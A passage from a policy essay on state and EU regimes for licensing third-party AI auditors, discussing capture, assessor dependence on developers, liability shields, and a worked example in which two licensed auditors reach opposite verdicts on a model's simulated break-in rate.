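The obvious danger is capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors know how the systems work and might expose one another's bad habits, but they also share an interest in an easy standard. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, as the source of the bill, so Fathom helped design the market for what it promotes. The design may still be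 good, but the state should hear from people who gain nothing from more audits.

A licensed assessor may also depend on the developer's goodwill. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reproduces a report that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. An assessor could comply with every rule on fees and still be unable to do the work if the developer withheld computing power. A state could reduce this dependence by making developers supply a fixed amount of computing power, or by paying for it from a levy.

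Weak standards are harder to fix. CDT warns that badly designed outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A state can designate an honest, competent organisation whose tests are still a poor guide to real harm. The state may revise its criteria and remove organisations that perform poorly, but the agency would need some way to find them, such as repeating a sample of their tests, and SB 813 doesn't require that.

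People disagree most about liability shields. Developers would be more willing to volunteer for audits if a clean result protected them in court, and smaller companies might value the certainty. But suppose a lenient assessor certifies Larkfield, and Larkfield's model then causes $30 million of damage. If the certificate blocks the victims' lawsuit, they bear the cost of the assessor's mistake. The final version of SB 813 handles this better because a court can consider the audit and still find Larkfield at fault. A legislature that wanted to offer more protection could limit it to developers that disclosed every assessment they commissioned and didn't choose their own assessor.

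### Two licensed auditors, two answers

Suppose Larkfield has annual revenue of $900 million and a model large enough to fall under the Illinois law. In its framework, Larkfield promises to restrict access to any model that completes more than 20 of 100 simulated break-ins. It releases a new model without restrictions.

The first auditor gives the model one attempt at each break-in. It completes 15, so the auditor reports that Larkfield kept its promise. The second allows three attempts. If the model has a 15% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, it should complete about 39 (1 − 0.85³ = 0.386), so this auditor reports a breach. Larkfield's framework doesn't specify the number of attempts. Both auditors are competent, hold the same state licence and describe their methods accurately.

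Illinois requires only one audit, so Larkfield could hire just the first auditor. If it hired both, it would have to publish any report made for the annual audit, but the act doesn't clearly cover a test commissioned under another contract. The attorney general could sue Larkfield for breaking a promise in its framework, and a court would have to decide what the promise meant. The favourable report wouldn't bind the court, but it could help Larkfield, because the act excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

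Under SB 813, the state could keep both auditors on its list. Neither would have violated an identified standard unless it specified the number of attempts. If someone later sued over a break-in, both audits might be relevant evidence, provided each followed an identified standard. Nobody would have to resolve the auditors' disagreement before such a lawsuit.

AB 1405 would require each auditor to tell Larkfield the scope, evidence and limitations of its audit. The first auditor would probably have to mention that it hadn't tested repeated attempts. But Larkfield could still quote the good result and keep both reports private, since a difference in method isn't misconduct.

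If Larkfield had signed the accord, the dispute would go to its board committee. The committee would have to ensure that the company fixed the issues its assessors identified, but it could accept the first auditor's view that there was nothing to fix. No regulator would have to see either report.

Under the EU code, the AI Office would probably see both evaluations if Larkfield had used both in assessing the model. The office could ask why the results differed, and the Commission could order a third test. Repeating the test with three attempts might confirm the figure of 39, but it wouldn't show whether one attempt or three was the right basis for Larkfield's threshold. That depends on how persistent real attackers are and how much risk is acceptable. Under the AI Act, the Commission can make that judgement and require changes to the model if it finds a serious systemic risk. In Illinois,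 the attorney general would have to argue the point from the wording of Larkfield's own framework.
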